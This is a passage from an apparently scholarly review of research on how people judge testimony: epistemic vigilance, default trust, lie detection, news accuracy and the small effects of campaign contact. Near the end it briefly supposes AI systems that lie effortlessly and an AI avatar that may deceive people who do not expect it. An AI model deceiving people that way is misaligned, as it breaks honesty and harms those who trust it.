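The way people weigh advice works less well when it comes from a group. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel report that people give about the same total weight to other opinions whether they see two, four or eight of them. If eight other opinions are independent and as good as yours, they should get eight ninths of the weight. Giving them a quarter in total would reduce your average squared error only to 0.57 of what it would be if you used your opinion alone, instead of 0.11. You might suspect that the eight people had copied one another or were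 working together, but without such a suspicion, giving them so little weight wastes useful information.

### Judging the speaker's competence and motives

Sperber and colleagues point out that a reliable speaker must be both competent and benevolent, and that the same person can be reliable in one situation and not in another. For example, you might trust Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when she is selling one.

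People respond strongly to competence they have seen for themselves. Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, asked 151 people in the United States to judge which of two squiggly lines was longer, for ten pairs of lines. In half the pairs, the shorter line tended to look longer. After each answer, participants saw the answers of one or more supposed earlier participants, could change their own, and then learned which was correct. On the tenth pair, 71% were wrong at first. Of these, 82% switched after seeing the answer of one person who had been right all nine times before, 80% after seeing the answer of a large majority in a group whose majorities had been right, and 58% after seeing the answer of one person who had been confident only when correct.

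These people abandoned their own visual judgments after nine quick comparisons. A stranger can therefore build a useful track record even in a short exchange, if the listener can check each claim as he makes it. But the experimenters supplied the correct answers here, and a stranger on the telephone has no equally trustworthy way to prove himself right. The participants also had no reason to think that the other person wanted to mislead them about the length of a line.

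Mercier and colleagues then gave new participants only a description of the other person's expertise instead of the nine rounds, and significantly fewer deferred. This suggests that a caller who merely says he is a senior fraud investigator should impress people less than one who demonstrates his expertise. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people formed opinions of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

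Motives are harder to study, because the experimenter has to give the speaker a reason to lie. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) used a kind of table that people often misread. For example, a table might show that 98 patients recovered on drug A and 49 did not, while 63 recovered on drug B and 21 did not. Drug B has the higher recovery rate, at three quarters compared with two thirds for drug A. But most people think drug A works better, because more patients recovered on it. In earlier studies, only 30% to 40% of people read such tables correctly.

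Gierth and Bromme showed participants a table like this about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet by a fictitious Martin Neumann, who had misread it. They introduced him as a university scientist, a spokesman for a public health insurer or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer. His tweet claimed either that chocolate milk was better for memory than plain milk or that it was worse. When the lobbyist praised his own product, about 54% of participants read the table correctly, compared with about 33% when he criticised it. For the scientist and the insurer's spokesman, the direction of the claim made no detectable difference. Participants who had read the table correctly were also more likely to think that Neumann had meant to deceive people, but only when he was a lobbyist promoting his product.

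Suspicion seems to have made people think harder, and the improvement was greater among those who were good with numbers. But of the 507 people who took part, 214 could not say afterwards who Neumann was, and the researchers left them out. That left 107 people in the two lobbyist groups combined. Gierth and Bromme also did not test whether the lobbyist's effect was larger than the others', so it may not be special to him. Vigilance that depends on noticing who is speaking is of limited use if two people in five don't notice, and it doesn't help against a speaker who hides his interest, such as a fraudster who says he is calling to protect your money.

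People are also bad at telling from someone's manner that he is lying. They do form impressions quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people who saw faces for a tenth of a second gave trustworthiness ratings that correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had no time limit. But research on lie detection shows that even trained people do badly when they rely on behaviour. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* bases its case for the greater importance of honest speakers partly on this research. The research is a good objection to the idea that people protect themselves by reading a stranger's face or voice. It doesn't affect the lobbyist experiment, where participants had only a job title and a claim to go on.

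Children prefer kind speakers before they can recognise lies. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) reported three studies with children aged three to five. Even three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand that something a known liar said was false until they were four. They also began to recognise lies from a speaker they knew intended to deceive them at about four, and kept improving until about six. A three-year-old can therefore choose the right person to listen to when two people disagree, but still be misled when the only speaker is a liar.

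### What familiarity adds

A familiar speaker usually has a track record and a reason to be kind, so it is hard to tell whether familiarity itself matters. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tried to separate familiarity from accuracy. Two preschool teachers, one who worked with the children and one who was a stranger, gave 61 children aged three to five conflicting names and uses for objects they had never seen. According to Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013), the researchers varied which teacher was familiar, so the results can't come from one woman being more likeable. At the start, children of all three ages trusted the teacher they knew more than the stranger.

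The teachers then named some more objects. Half the children saw the familiar teacher get the names right and the unfamiliar one get them wrong, and the other half saw the reverse. Corriveau and Harris report that this barely affected the three-year-olds, who still preferred the teacher they knew. Four- and five-year-olds trusted the familiar teacher more if she had been right and less if she had been wrong, and the loss of trust was greatest among the five-year-olds. Corriveau et al. (2008), who summarised the study before it appeared in print, say that the older children's preference reversed when the familiar teacher had been wrong.

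Plausibility can also outweigh familiarity. Corriveau, Pickard and Harris (2011) describe an experiment in which children saw pictures of animals that mixed two species, such as one that was mostly rabbit and partly squirrel. Each child's mother called it a squirrel, and a stranger called it a rabbit. The children tended to side with the stranger.

These results fit the claim that people are initially wary of strangers, but they also limit its force. A few correct answers, or the evidence of their own eyes, overcame the children's wariness. The children were also choosing between two people, whereas someone phoned by a stranger usually hears only the stranger. A child who prefers her own teacher might readily believe a stranger if nobody contradicted him.

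Naming a rabbit carried no risk, either. *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, another study of children, came a little closer to testing a risky action. A zookeeper and a maternal figure told children about an animal hidden in a crate. The children said who was correct and had a chance to touch the animal, which was really a stuffed toy. Younger children generally agreed with the zookeeper, but they touched the animal more readily when the maternal figure had said something good about it. They seem to have relied on the zookeeper to learn what the animal was like, but on the maternal figure when deciding whether to touch it. Older children did not show the same split, so this is only a hint that people rely more on goodwill when they have to act.

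There is otherwise little evidence on how people respond to higher stakes. Trouche and colleagues paid participants 50 cents for about six minutes' work, and Mercier and colleagues offered a bonus of another 50 cents for accuracy. Their experiments support what premise 3 claims about the speaker, but its claim about high-stakes actions rests mainly on the evolutionary reasoning and on what happens outside the laboratory.

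### How an argument can replace trust

Someone you have no reason to trust can still change your mind by giving you reasons you can check for yourself. Suppose Anna is looking at Ben and Ben is looking at Carla. Anna has paid for her ticket and Carla has not. Is somebody who has paid looking at somebody who hasn't? The answer is yes, although it may seem at first that we can't know, because we know nothing about Ben. If Ben has paid, he is looking at Carla, who hasn't, and if he hasn't paid, Anna, who has, is looking at him.

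*Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews experiments on how people respond to majorities. When groups discussed logical problems, the quality of the arguments counted for much more than how many people agreed on an answer. One person with the correct answer nearly always won over a group that agreed on a wrong one, if she could produce good arguments. In some of the experiments, people usually accepted a strong argument from a minority and almost never accepted a weak one from a majority.

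Good arguments can also spread through more people than trust in a good source can. Mercier and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged simple visual displays and passed their answers down a chain. Good performers influenced the people after them, but the influence disappeared within three steps because everyone gave too much weight to their own first impression. A logical argument can pass down a chain indefinitely because each person can work through it again. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the correct answer to a reasoning problem and asked them to convince someone else. The participants made up poor arguments, and none mentioned that an expert had given them the answer.

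Mercier groups these findings under the term open vigilance. Mercier (2021) argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. A stranger has not earned that trust, so his unsupported claims should persuade people very little, but his arguments could persuade them a great deal. This matters for AI systems because they can produce facts and arguments on almost any subject within seconds.

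People who change their minds because an AI system gives them good arguments are using their judgement well, so the change doesn't show that their vigilance has failed. Sperber and Mercier think that reasoning evolved partly so that speakers could convince cautious listeners and listeners could tell when they ought to be convinced.

However, logical problems are an unusually favourable case, because the question contains everything the listener needs. Most arguments about practical matters include something the listener must take on trust. The bank caller argues that thieves have got into your account and will take whatever is in it, so you should move your money. There is little wrong with the reasoning, but an argument like this should persuade you no more than its weakest premise does, and you have only a stranger's word that there are any thieves.

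A speaker can also exploit the way people check arguments. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara answers that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. She reminds Andy of something he may already know and lets him draw the conclusion, so he doesn't have to trust her judgement. But suppose Andy knows that Steve's mother lives in New York and doesn't think of it because nobody mentions it. He checks Barbara's hint only against the beliefs that come to mind, and she has influenced which ones do. Someone who wanted to mislead him could do it this way without saying anything false.

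### Whether the caution is evolved or learned

Adults have had decades to learn their caution, so children are a better test of where it comes from. Plausibility checking, at least, starts very early. Sperber and colleagues report that children notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and that by age two they often try to correct statements they believe are false.

Children become vigilant against deception surprisingly late. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which a child had to find a sticker under one of two bowls, and an adult always pointed to the empty one. The experimenters told the children that the adult was tricky and would keep the sticker if they lost, and the children saw after each round where it had been. After ten rounds, the three-year-olds still had not learned to choose the other bowl. If deception was dangerous enough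 for natural selection to shape a defence against it, an evolutionary account has to explain why that defence does not work at age three.

One possible explanation is that small children didn't need to be suspicious. Their parents did most of the talking and wanted them to survive, so the children did well to believe them. They needed suspicion more once they began to deal with other children. Mascaro and Morin suggest that three-year-olds already have most of the abilities they need but don't use them because they expect people to be honest. Children of that age can reject a confident statement that contradicts what they see or remember, so they have the self-control to disagree. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, likewise attribute these difficulties to a trusting attitude that helps children communicate.

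In Mascaro and Sperber (2019), *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, a malevolent character indicated the empty one of two boxes with a marker or an arrow, which the children had not seen used in this way. Three- and four-year-olds learned to avoid the box the character indicated. So they can learn to do the opposite of what a signal suggests, and their trust in pointing seems to stop them from doing so in the sticker game.

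Simple learning from experience has trouble explaining why three-year-olds learn nothing from ten rounds of losing stickers. They don't seem to learn much about deception from games either. Mascaro and Morin report that three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek will announce where they are going to hide. But the late appearance of suspicion doesn't show whether it is inherited or learned, since inherited traits such as adult teeth can also appear late. Mascaro and Morin's own explanation includes a good deal of learning, because they think children revise their expectations of honesty as they spend more time with their peers.

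The evidence fits the idea that people inherit an ability to check messages and sources, and that how suspicious they are depends on experience. To test this, researchers could compare children who grow up among many dishonest people with children who meet very few. If the first group became suspicious a year or two earlier, or stayed more suspicious as adults, experience would account for much of their suspicion.

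## The case that people believe by default

An older theory, known as *default trust*, holds that people accept what others tell them unless something makes them doubt it. It explains why three-year-olds look for a sticker under the wrong bowl ten times in a row at least as well as the theory of vigilance does. Default trust threatens premise 3, because a stranger who wanted someone's savings would not have to overcome any built-in resistance and would only have to avoid arousing suspicion.

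### Whether understanding a statement means believing it

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that God had given people two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others tell them. He called the second the principle of credulity. Later philosophers, whose arguments Sperber and colleagues review, argued instead from what language requires. If people said "rain" as often on dry days as on wet ones, no child could learn what the word meant, so a shared language seems to require that most statements be true. In 1993 Tyler Burge argued that listeners are entitled to accept whatever a speaker presents as true if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

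This supports trust in ordinary talk but is compatible with a lot of lying. English would survive if every unsolicited investment offer were fraudulent, because children learn words like "profit" from other people. Burge's principle is also about what listeners may reasonably believe, and people might in fact trust more or less than is reasonable.

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested whether people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and reject it only in a second step. If so, Gilbert reasoned, a distraction should interrupt the second step and leave the belief in place. The researchers told participants that they would have to learn some Hopi words, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. On some trials they distracted the participants while they were taking in the signal. Afterwards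 the participants had to say which sentences were true. They tended to remember false sentences as true when something had distracted them from the word FALSE.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone followed this up in 1993 by having people read reports of robberies in which the colour of the type marked some statements as false. Readers who had to watch for a particular digit while reading gave the robber a much longer prison sentence when the false statements made his crime sound worse, even though they knew which colour meant false.

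Sperber and his co-authors reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Checking takes effort, and nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. If someone then has to guess, "true" is sensible, since somebody did assert the sentence. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative if false. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, for example, tells you a good deal about Patrick. The automatic acceptance disappeared with these sentences. Richter and colleagues (2009) found that distraction also had little effect when people knew enough about the subject to reject a false statement.

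These replies show that people can understand a statement without first believing it. They are less convincing against the robbery experiment, where a false detail was easy to picture and clearly relevant to the prison sentence. But the readers were not actually sending anyone to prison, and they faced no consequences for getting it wrong.

The experiments do little to settle whether humans began gullible or wary. Gilbert's distracted participants tended to believe what they read, which is weak evidence against Mercier's view that openness depends on checking. But Hasson's participants didn't automatically believe what they read, which is evidence against the idea that checking was added later to a gullible mind.

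Defenders of default trust accept that people become critical when circumstances call for it. Sperber and his co-authors ask how people could recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant. Levy's answer, in *In Trust We Trust* (2022), combines both views. He thinks that people trust by default in their conscious thinking, while unconscious processes monitor the speaker and alert them to signs of bad faith or incompetence. If he is right, people's ability to resist deception depends largely on how well those processes detect such signs.

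### How badly people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies when they have only a stranger's manner to go on. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of decades of experiments in which people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They leaned towards trust, accepting 61% of the true statements but catching only 47% of the lies.

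In a review of this research, Michaelian explains that people look for the wrong signs of lying. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars looked away more than honest people, six found that they did so less, and 35 found no difference. Experience doesn't seem to help much, even for police officers. Some researchers object that the experiments usually involve strangers and that people would be better at detecting lies by someone they knew. Michaelian points out that studies of people in close relationships contradict this.

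In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine built these findings into truth-default theory. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so a listener who assumes honesty is usually right and avoids the trouble of checking. Levine argues that in everyday conversation, people don't even consider that someone might be lying unless something prompts them to. If so, the experiments understate how trusting people are, because the judges know they are looking for liars.

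Levine thinks judges do slightly better than chance because a few people lie so badly that almost everyone notices, while the rest give no useful clues. If judges believe 61% of the speakers who give no clues, honest or not, only about one liar in eight has to be obvious for judges to detect 47% of lies. Speakers also differ much more in how honest they seem than judges do in skill, which supports his explanation. Obvious liars are presumably rarer among people who lie for a living, so a practised fraudster should be harder to detect than the volunteers in these experiments.

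This looks like a serious problem for premise 3, but people can protect themselves without recognising liars. Suppose that 95% of strangers are honest, and that a listener is exactly as good at judging them as Bond and DePaulo's figures imply. If a stranger seems honest to her, the probability that he really is honest becomes

(0.95 × 0.61) / (0.95 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.53) ≈ 0.956.

If he seems dishonest, it falls to about 0.940, so her impression of him hardly changes the figure. By the threshold from the evolutionary argument, she should act at 0.940 as long as the possible loss is less than about 16 times the gain, and at 0.956 as long as it is less than about 22 times. Her impression should therefore affect her decision only when the loss is between about 16 and 22 times the gain. If the loss is smaller, she should trust him however he seems, and if it is larger, she should refuse.

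A listener who followed this rule would take directions from almost anyone but would turn down every stranger who offered her £500 for a loan of £20,000. She would be less safe from a caller who claims to work in her bank's fraud department, because he makes the gain look as large as the loss. To refuse him, she would have to know that strangers who ask people to move their savings are honest much less than 95% of the time.

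A listener who never considered that a stranger might be lying would be easy to exploit, because she would treat the probability that he was honest as 1, which is above every threshold. Truth-default theory therefore conflicts with premise 3 only if a high-stakes request doesn't by itself make people consider deception. The lie-detection experiments don't test whether it does, because the judges risk almost nothing by believing a liar.

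Levy adds that trying harder to spot liars can backfire. His example is BethAnn McLaughlin, a neuroscientist who invented an anonymous anthropology professor on Twitter and announced in July 2020 that the professor had died of covid. Some of the people she fooled said afterwards that they should have known. The professor had used stock photographs and sometimes answered questions addressed to McLaughlin. But a real professor hiding her identity might have done the same, and Levy thinks people who treated such things as warning signs would reject more honest speakers than liars. Bond and DePaulo's figures support this, since they imply that someone who judged 1,000 strangers by their manner, 50 of them liars, would disbelieve about 370 honest people to catch 24 liars.

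That is a poor trade-off when believing a liar does little harm. Most of what McLaughlin's followers accepted, such as where the professor worked, was harmless to believe, although the account also asked for donations.

### Why people doubt the news

People who judge news stories tend to err towards doubt instead. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. Participants could generally tell them apart, rating true items 1.12 standard deviations higher than false ones, a large difference by the usual standards of psychology. They were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Among the roughly 42,000 participants with individual ratings available,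 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news on average, and 59% leaned towards doubt.

The main difference between judging news and detecting lies is that news readers have more evidence to go on. Someone watching a stranger talk about his weekend has little to compare his statements with and can learn almost nothing from his manner. A reader can compare a headline with what she already knows. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true news. People's trust in news outlets also matches fact-checkers' ratings fairly closely.

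Readers are also used to friends and colleagues telling the truth, while many distrust journalists, and distrust news on social media even more. Many of the studies showed headlines as they would appear on Facebook, and readers doubted headlines more when they came with a picture.

The results also depend on how researchers choose the headlines. Most took their false stories from fact-checking websites, which may favour claims that are clearly false. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their participants, 10,170 people in the United States, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards belief. So we can't conclude that people are generally too sceptical of news, or that they have any fixed tendency to believe or doubt. There is better evidence that people can use the content of a message to judge it, though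 this ability was also weaker in these three papers.

People's politics affected how much they believed headlines but made no clear difference to how well they told true ones from false ones. They were much more doubtful of headlines that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations, and showed no clear lean toward belief or doubt on headlines that suited them. Plausibility checking would produce this pattern, since a headline that suits a reader's politics conflicts with fewer of her beliefs.

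A stranger on the telephone can deny his target the advantage that someone reading the news has. If he talks about a suspicious payment that only his department can see, she has little besides his voice to judge his claim by.

### Honest speakers or wary listeners

Michaelian argues that communication works, even though listeners are so bad at catching lies, because speakers are mostly honest. He accepts that people watch for deception to some extent, but denies that this filters out enough lies to explain why testimony is reliable.

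On his account, lying is hard work. Liars have to invent a story and keep it consistent, hold back the truth, and watch both their own behaviour and the listener's reaction. They may also feel ashamed, and they will lose their reputation if people find out. Some experiments support the claim about mental effort, since lies become easier to detect when researchers give liars something else to think about. These deterrents keep lies rare, so listeners can trust people by default and become suspicious only when someone behaves oddly.

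Michaelian also questions the evidence from children. In Mascaro and Sperber's experiments, the researchers told the children beforehand which puppet was mean or a liar. The results show that children can use such information, but not that they could have discovered it themselves.

Dan Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. Similarly, a shop with good security may catch very few thieves because few people try to steal from it. If Sperber is right, lies may be rare because of vigilance, so their rarity doesn't show that vigilance is unimportant.

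Michaelian and Sperber's group both reason from the fact that communication has survived. Sperber's group infers that listeners must be able to protect themselves, since speakers often have motives to mislead. Michaelian starts from listeners' inability to recognise lies and infers that speakers must seldom tell them. Both are trying to explain why communication has survived, so its survival can't show which of them is right.

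Their disagreement is also partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian notes that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. He calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for catching a lie as the speaker tells it. If later discovery counted as vigilance, listeners would deserve some of the credit he gives to speakers, because a liar loses his reputation only if somebody finds him out and remembers.

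An experiment could separate the two explanations. Each speaker would send one message to an anonymous listener and earn more if the listener believed something false. One group of speakers would know that nobody could check their messages, a second that listeners could examine a message before acting on it, and a third that listeners would later learn the truth and could warn the speaker's next partner. If very few speakers lied in any group, the result would support Michaelian's view that effort and shame keep people honest. If many lied in the first group and far fewer in the second, it would support Sperber. If lying fell only in the third group, the likely explanation would be that speakers feared for their reputation. Michaelian's theory also allows for that explanation, but it would give listeners a larger role than his definition of vigilance suggests.

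Michaelian's theory is the less reassuring of the two for someone whom a stranger is asking for money, because the honesty of most speakers doesn't protect a listener from the few who lie. Effort and shame may deter most people from lying, but a fraudster who reads the same script all day has little to invent and may feel no shame. Lying would also take no extra effort for a machine that could produce a false sentence as easily as a true one.

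Michaelian himself suggests that a strong tendency to trust may have suited people in small groups, where lies soon came out, but may no longer suit people who have many one-off dealings with others. This would be an *evolutionary mismatch*, in which an evolved disposition works badly because conditions differ from those that shaped it. Premise 4 of the original argument would then fail.

### What learners have to take on trust

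People may also have evolved to trust others because they need to learn things they can't check. In parts of the Amazon, people spend days grating, washing and cooking bitter cassava to remove the cyanide. Someone who skips a step may notice nothing wrong for years. A child who skipped every step she didn't understand could slowly poison herself, whereas copying them all would at worst waste some time. By the threshold rule, she should copy a step even if it is probably useless.

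The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed in 2009 that humans are especially ready to learn from what others show them, a trait they called natural pedagogy. When an adult makes eye contact with a child and shows her something, she tends to assume that he is teaching her how things are generally done. Shieber's *An Idle and Most False Imposition* points out that Sperber and his co-authors themselves accept that an appetite for cultural knowledge may bias people, especially children, towards believing what others tell them.

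Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010) found that young children's trust is strongest for speech. An adult misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong location or by placing an arrow on the wrong container. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard the adult kept believing her. Trust in speech seems to have misled them, much as trust in pointing did in the game with the bowls.

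This is good evidence that small children trust what people say, plausibly because it helps them learn from adults. It is weaker evidence about adults, since children begin to recognise lies at about four. It is also weaker evidence about trust in strangers, since the adults who taught an ancestral child to prepare food were usually her relatives and neighbours.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) proposed a safeguard that would let learners stay open to what others say while protecting them from deception. People can easily say things they don't believe, so learners should look for actions that a speaker would have good reason to avoid if he didn't believe what he was saying. A man who says that a mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats it. Henrich used the idea to explain why religious communities value fasting and other sacrifices, which persuade observers, including children,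 that the believers are sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, so learners who rely on this safeguard can still adopt false beliefs.

On Henrich's account, a stranger who wants someone's savings starts at a disadvantage because he asks her to take a risk that he isn't taking himself. Natural pedagogy suggests he could overcome this by presenting each step as the bank's normal procedure. He would then be asking her to follow instructions without seeing their purpose, as good learners do when they learn to prepare cassava.

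### Whether people follow status or allegiance instead of truth

Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that they are looking for the truth. He argues that to count as epistemic, vigilance would have to respond reliably to a speaker's honesty and competence, and that people are bad at judging both. He instead proposes *Machiavellian vigilance*, an evolved tendency to monitor other people's social status and protect one's own.

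Part of Shieber's evidence is that people judge status much better than honesty. When participants in one study looked at candid photographs of pairs of colleagues, their judgements of who ranked higher correlated strongly with the truth, at 0.71 when they saw both people together. But judgements of competence from faces seem superficial. In a 2009 experiment, adults and even children who saw only photographs of politicians predicted election results with more than 70% accuracy. Since faces don't reveal intelligence, Shieber concludes that real voters choose by looks.

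He also thinks that conversation makes little sense as an exchange of information, because people are keener to talk than to listen. But in the theory that Sperber and his co-authors propose, speakers want to influence listeners, which is a good reason to be keen to talk. They never claimed that speakers talk to learn.

The comparison between status and honesty is not quite fair either. Liars try to look honest, while the employees in candid photographs were not trying to hide their rank, so people could care equally about both traits and still judge honesty less accurately. The evidence about competence comes from people who had only a face to judge by. People do better with better evidence, like the participants who gave up their own judgement about which line was longer after seeing someone else be right nine times in a row. Shieber may well be right that status influences whom people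 believe, but he hasn't shown that it replaces concern for the truth.

Pascal Boyer makes a more limited claim in *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* (2011). He observes that someone who insists that homeopathy cured her cold may still demand evidence before she buys a dishwasher. He suggests that people share some information because it is useful and some because the response shows whose side the listener is on. His example is the rumour that the American government created crack cocaine to harm black people. Speaker and listener already know that crack is dangerous, so the rumour doesn't affect whether they take it. But a listener who scoffs puts himself outside the speaker's group, and one who agrees moves closer to it.

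In a comment on Boyer's essay, Mercier pointed out that a single message can serve both purposes. He suggested distinguishing between the mental processes people use to evaluate a message, each of which could be more or less active. This seems better than sorting messages into two kinds, and it allows that people may hold a belief out of loyalty and then act on it.

Boyer's own main example shows how much harm people can do by acting on a false belief. Parents who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism formed a movement with its own websites and meetings, and some doctors sold them expensive, untested treatments, including painful testosterone injections. But the parents had joined a community that shared their distress and praised these doctors as heroes, so this was not a case of quick persuasion by a stranger.

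The *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* uses anthropology to make a broader objection, that successful deception is common even in small societies where people know each other well. Among the Mande people of West Africa, for example, certain clans of blacksmiths guard the secrets of their trade, and nearly everyone believes these blacksmiths have inherited a dangerous spiritual power. Clan members encourage the belief, which keeps outsiders from taking up their craft.

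The blacksmiths generally believe in the power themselves, so the example is not a clear case of lying. But it does show that people can go on for generations holding a belief that benefits others at their expense, when they can't test it and everyone around them agrees. The reviewer adds that people are often reluctant to challenge a convention openly because they fear losing status. Even Mercier once gave twenty euros to a man who pretended to be a doctor, partly because it would have been awkward to call him a fraud.

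The pretend doctor had no reputation of his own, so he relied on that of a respected profession. If vigilance allows people to accept what their whole community vouches for, a stranger may not need to build trust. He can claim a role they already trust, perhaps in only a few seconds.

### What happens when a stranger asks for something costly

These theories make different predictions about what a stranger's costly request will meet with, and about what would help it succeed.

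| Theory | Likely response | What would help the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic vigilance | Refusal | Reasons the listener finds convincing, or claims she can't compare with what she knows |
| Automatic belief | Belief at first, then refusal if she has time to think | Distraction and hurry |
| Truth-default theory | Trust, unless something prompts suspicion | A story in which nothing seems odd |
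| Honest speakers (Michaelian) | Trust, unless the stranger gives himself away | Practice at lying |
| Cultural learning | Refusal, unless the request looks like instruction in how things are done | An official-sounding procedure, or a show of sharing the risk |
| Machiavellian vigilance (Shieber) | Depends on the stranger's apparent rank | Signs of high status |
| Group allegiance (Boyer) | Refusal when the facts matter to the listener | A way to make refusal look disloyal |

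Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a fraudster who hurries his victim while posing as a senior official would benefit from more than one of them. The sharpest disagreement is between vigilance and truth-default theory, and a simple warning could test it. Suppose a stranger is about to call a group of people with a costly request, and researchers first remind half of them that callers sometimes lie. The reminder should make little difference if people are normally vigilant, because a costly request would put them on guard anyway, but a large difference if the possibility of a lie doesn't normally occur to them.

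The person in Barnes's scenario has such a warning, since he knows before talking to her charismatic AI avatar that it may lie. Truth-default theory therefore does not predict that he will simply trust it. The theory gives more reason to worry about an AI system that approaches people who do not know it might deceive them.

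## What campaigns, advertising and propaganda achieve

Election campaigns send strangers to ask people for their votes, and the voters usually know what these strangers want. Researchers have used real campaigns to measure how much a leaflet, a phone call or a doorstep conversation changes someone's choice. These contacts change very little in American general elections, a result often cited by people who doubt that persuasion is easy.

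### Leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. The researchers compared voters contacted by real campaigns with similar voters who were not contacted. The campaigns had chosen whom to contact and what to say. The table gives the average effect on support for the campaign's candidate or cause, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well).

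| Contact | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months, existing studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
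| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means a campaign wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Some of these experiments relied on surveys, where people might misreport their vote. But experiments that used actual vote counts found an average effect of −0.02 percentage points.

Many of the existing studies tested only letters or advertisements, and those on personal contact were too small to be very informative. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It recruited voters by post for online surveys on many subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with the later visit. Canvassers then gave each voter who answered the door either a persuasive message or a placebo message. They asked voters in the persuasion group which issue mattered most to them and explained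 the candidates' records on it. This partly tailored, face-to-face conversation still seems to have changed fewer than two votes in a hundred.

The same organisation did much better in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11pp, measured a week later. In the 2016 Senate race in Ohio, they gained about 6pp in late August and early September, but the gain had disappeared by election day, and the same programme had no detectable effect when run in the final weeks. In an earlier experiment, television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, won him about 5pp many months before the election, but the effect was gone within a week.

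Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to the information voters already have. In a general election, most people can use the party label to decide how to vote, and by the last weeks they have already heard as much about the candidates as they care to remember. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party label and a canvasser can give them information that matters to their decision.

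The results are weak evidence that people distrust strangers, because the canvassers were strangers in Philadelphia too. If voters had resisted mainly because the canvassers were unfamiliar, they should have resisted in both places. Plausibility checking fits the pattern better, because voters can only compare a message with beliefs they already have.

A mailing in Oregon also fits this explanation. Before the 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who agreed with it. Many did not realise that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The group wrote to tell them, and support for his opponent rose by 3.9 percentage points. These voters changed their minds because a stranger gave them relevant information, as we would expect of people who evaluate messages sensibly.

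Canvassers also found it easier to get people to vote than to change whom they voted for. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points. Voting takes some time and effort, so the canvassers changed what people did, though presumably most of those people already thought they ought to vote.

### Advertisements that people had to watch

Someone who throws a leaflet away unread never received its message, so she can't be said to have resisted it. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments that avoided this problem by showing people advertisements in a survey. In 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, representative samples of Americans, about 34,000 people in total, were shown new advertisements or, in the control group, an advertisement for car insurance.

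On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.020. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the effect on voting could range from slightly negative to about 2 percentage points. According to the paper's *Errata*, which changes none of its conclusions, between 91% and 96% of those who saw a campaign advertisement said afterwards that they had seen one. Participants answered the questions straight after watching, before the effect had time to fade.

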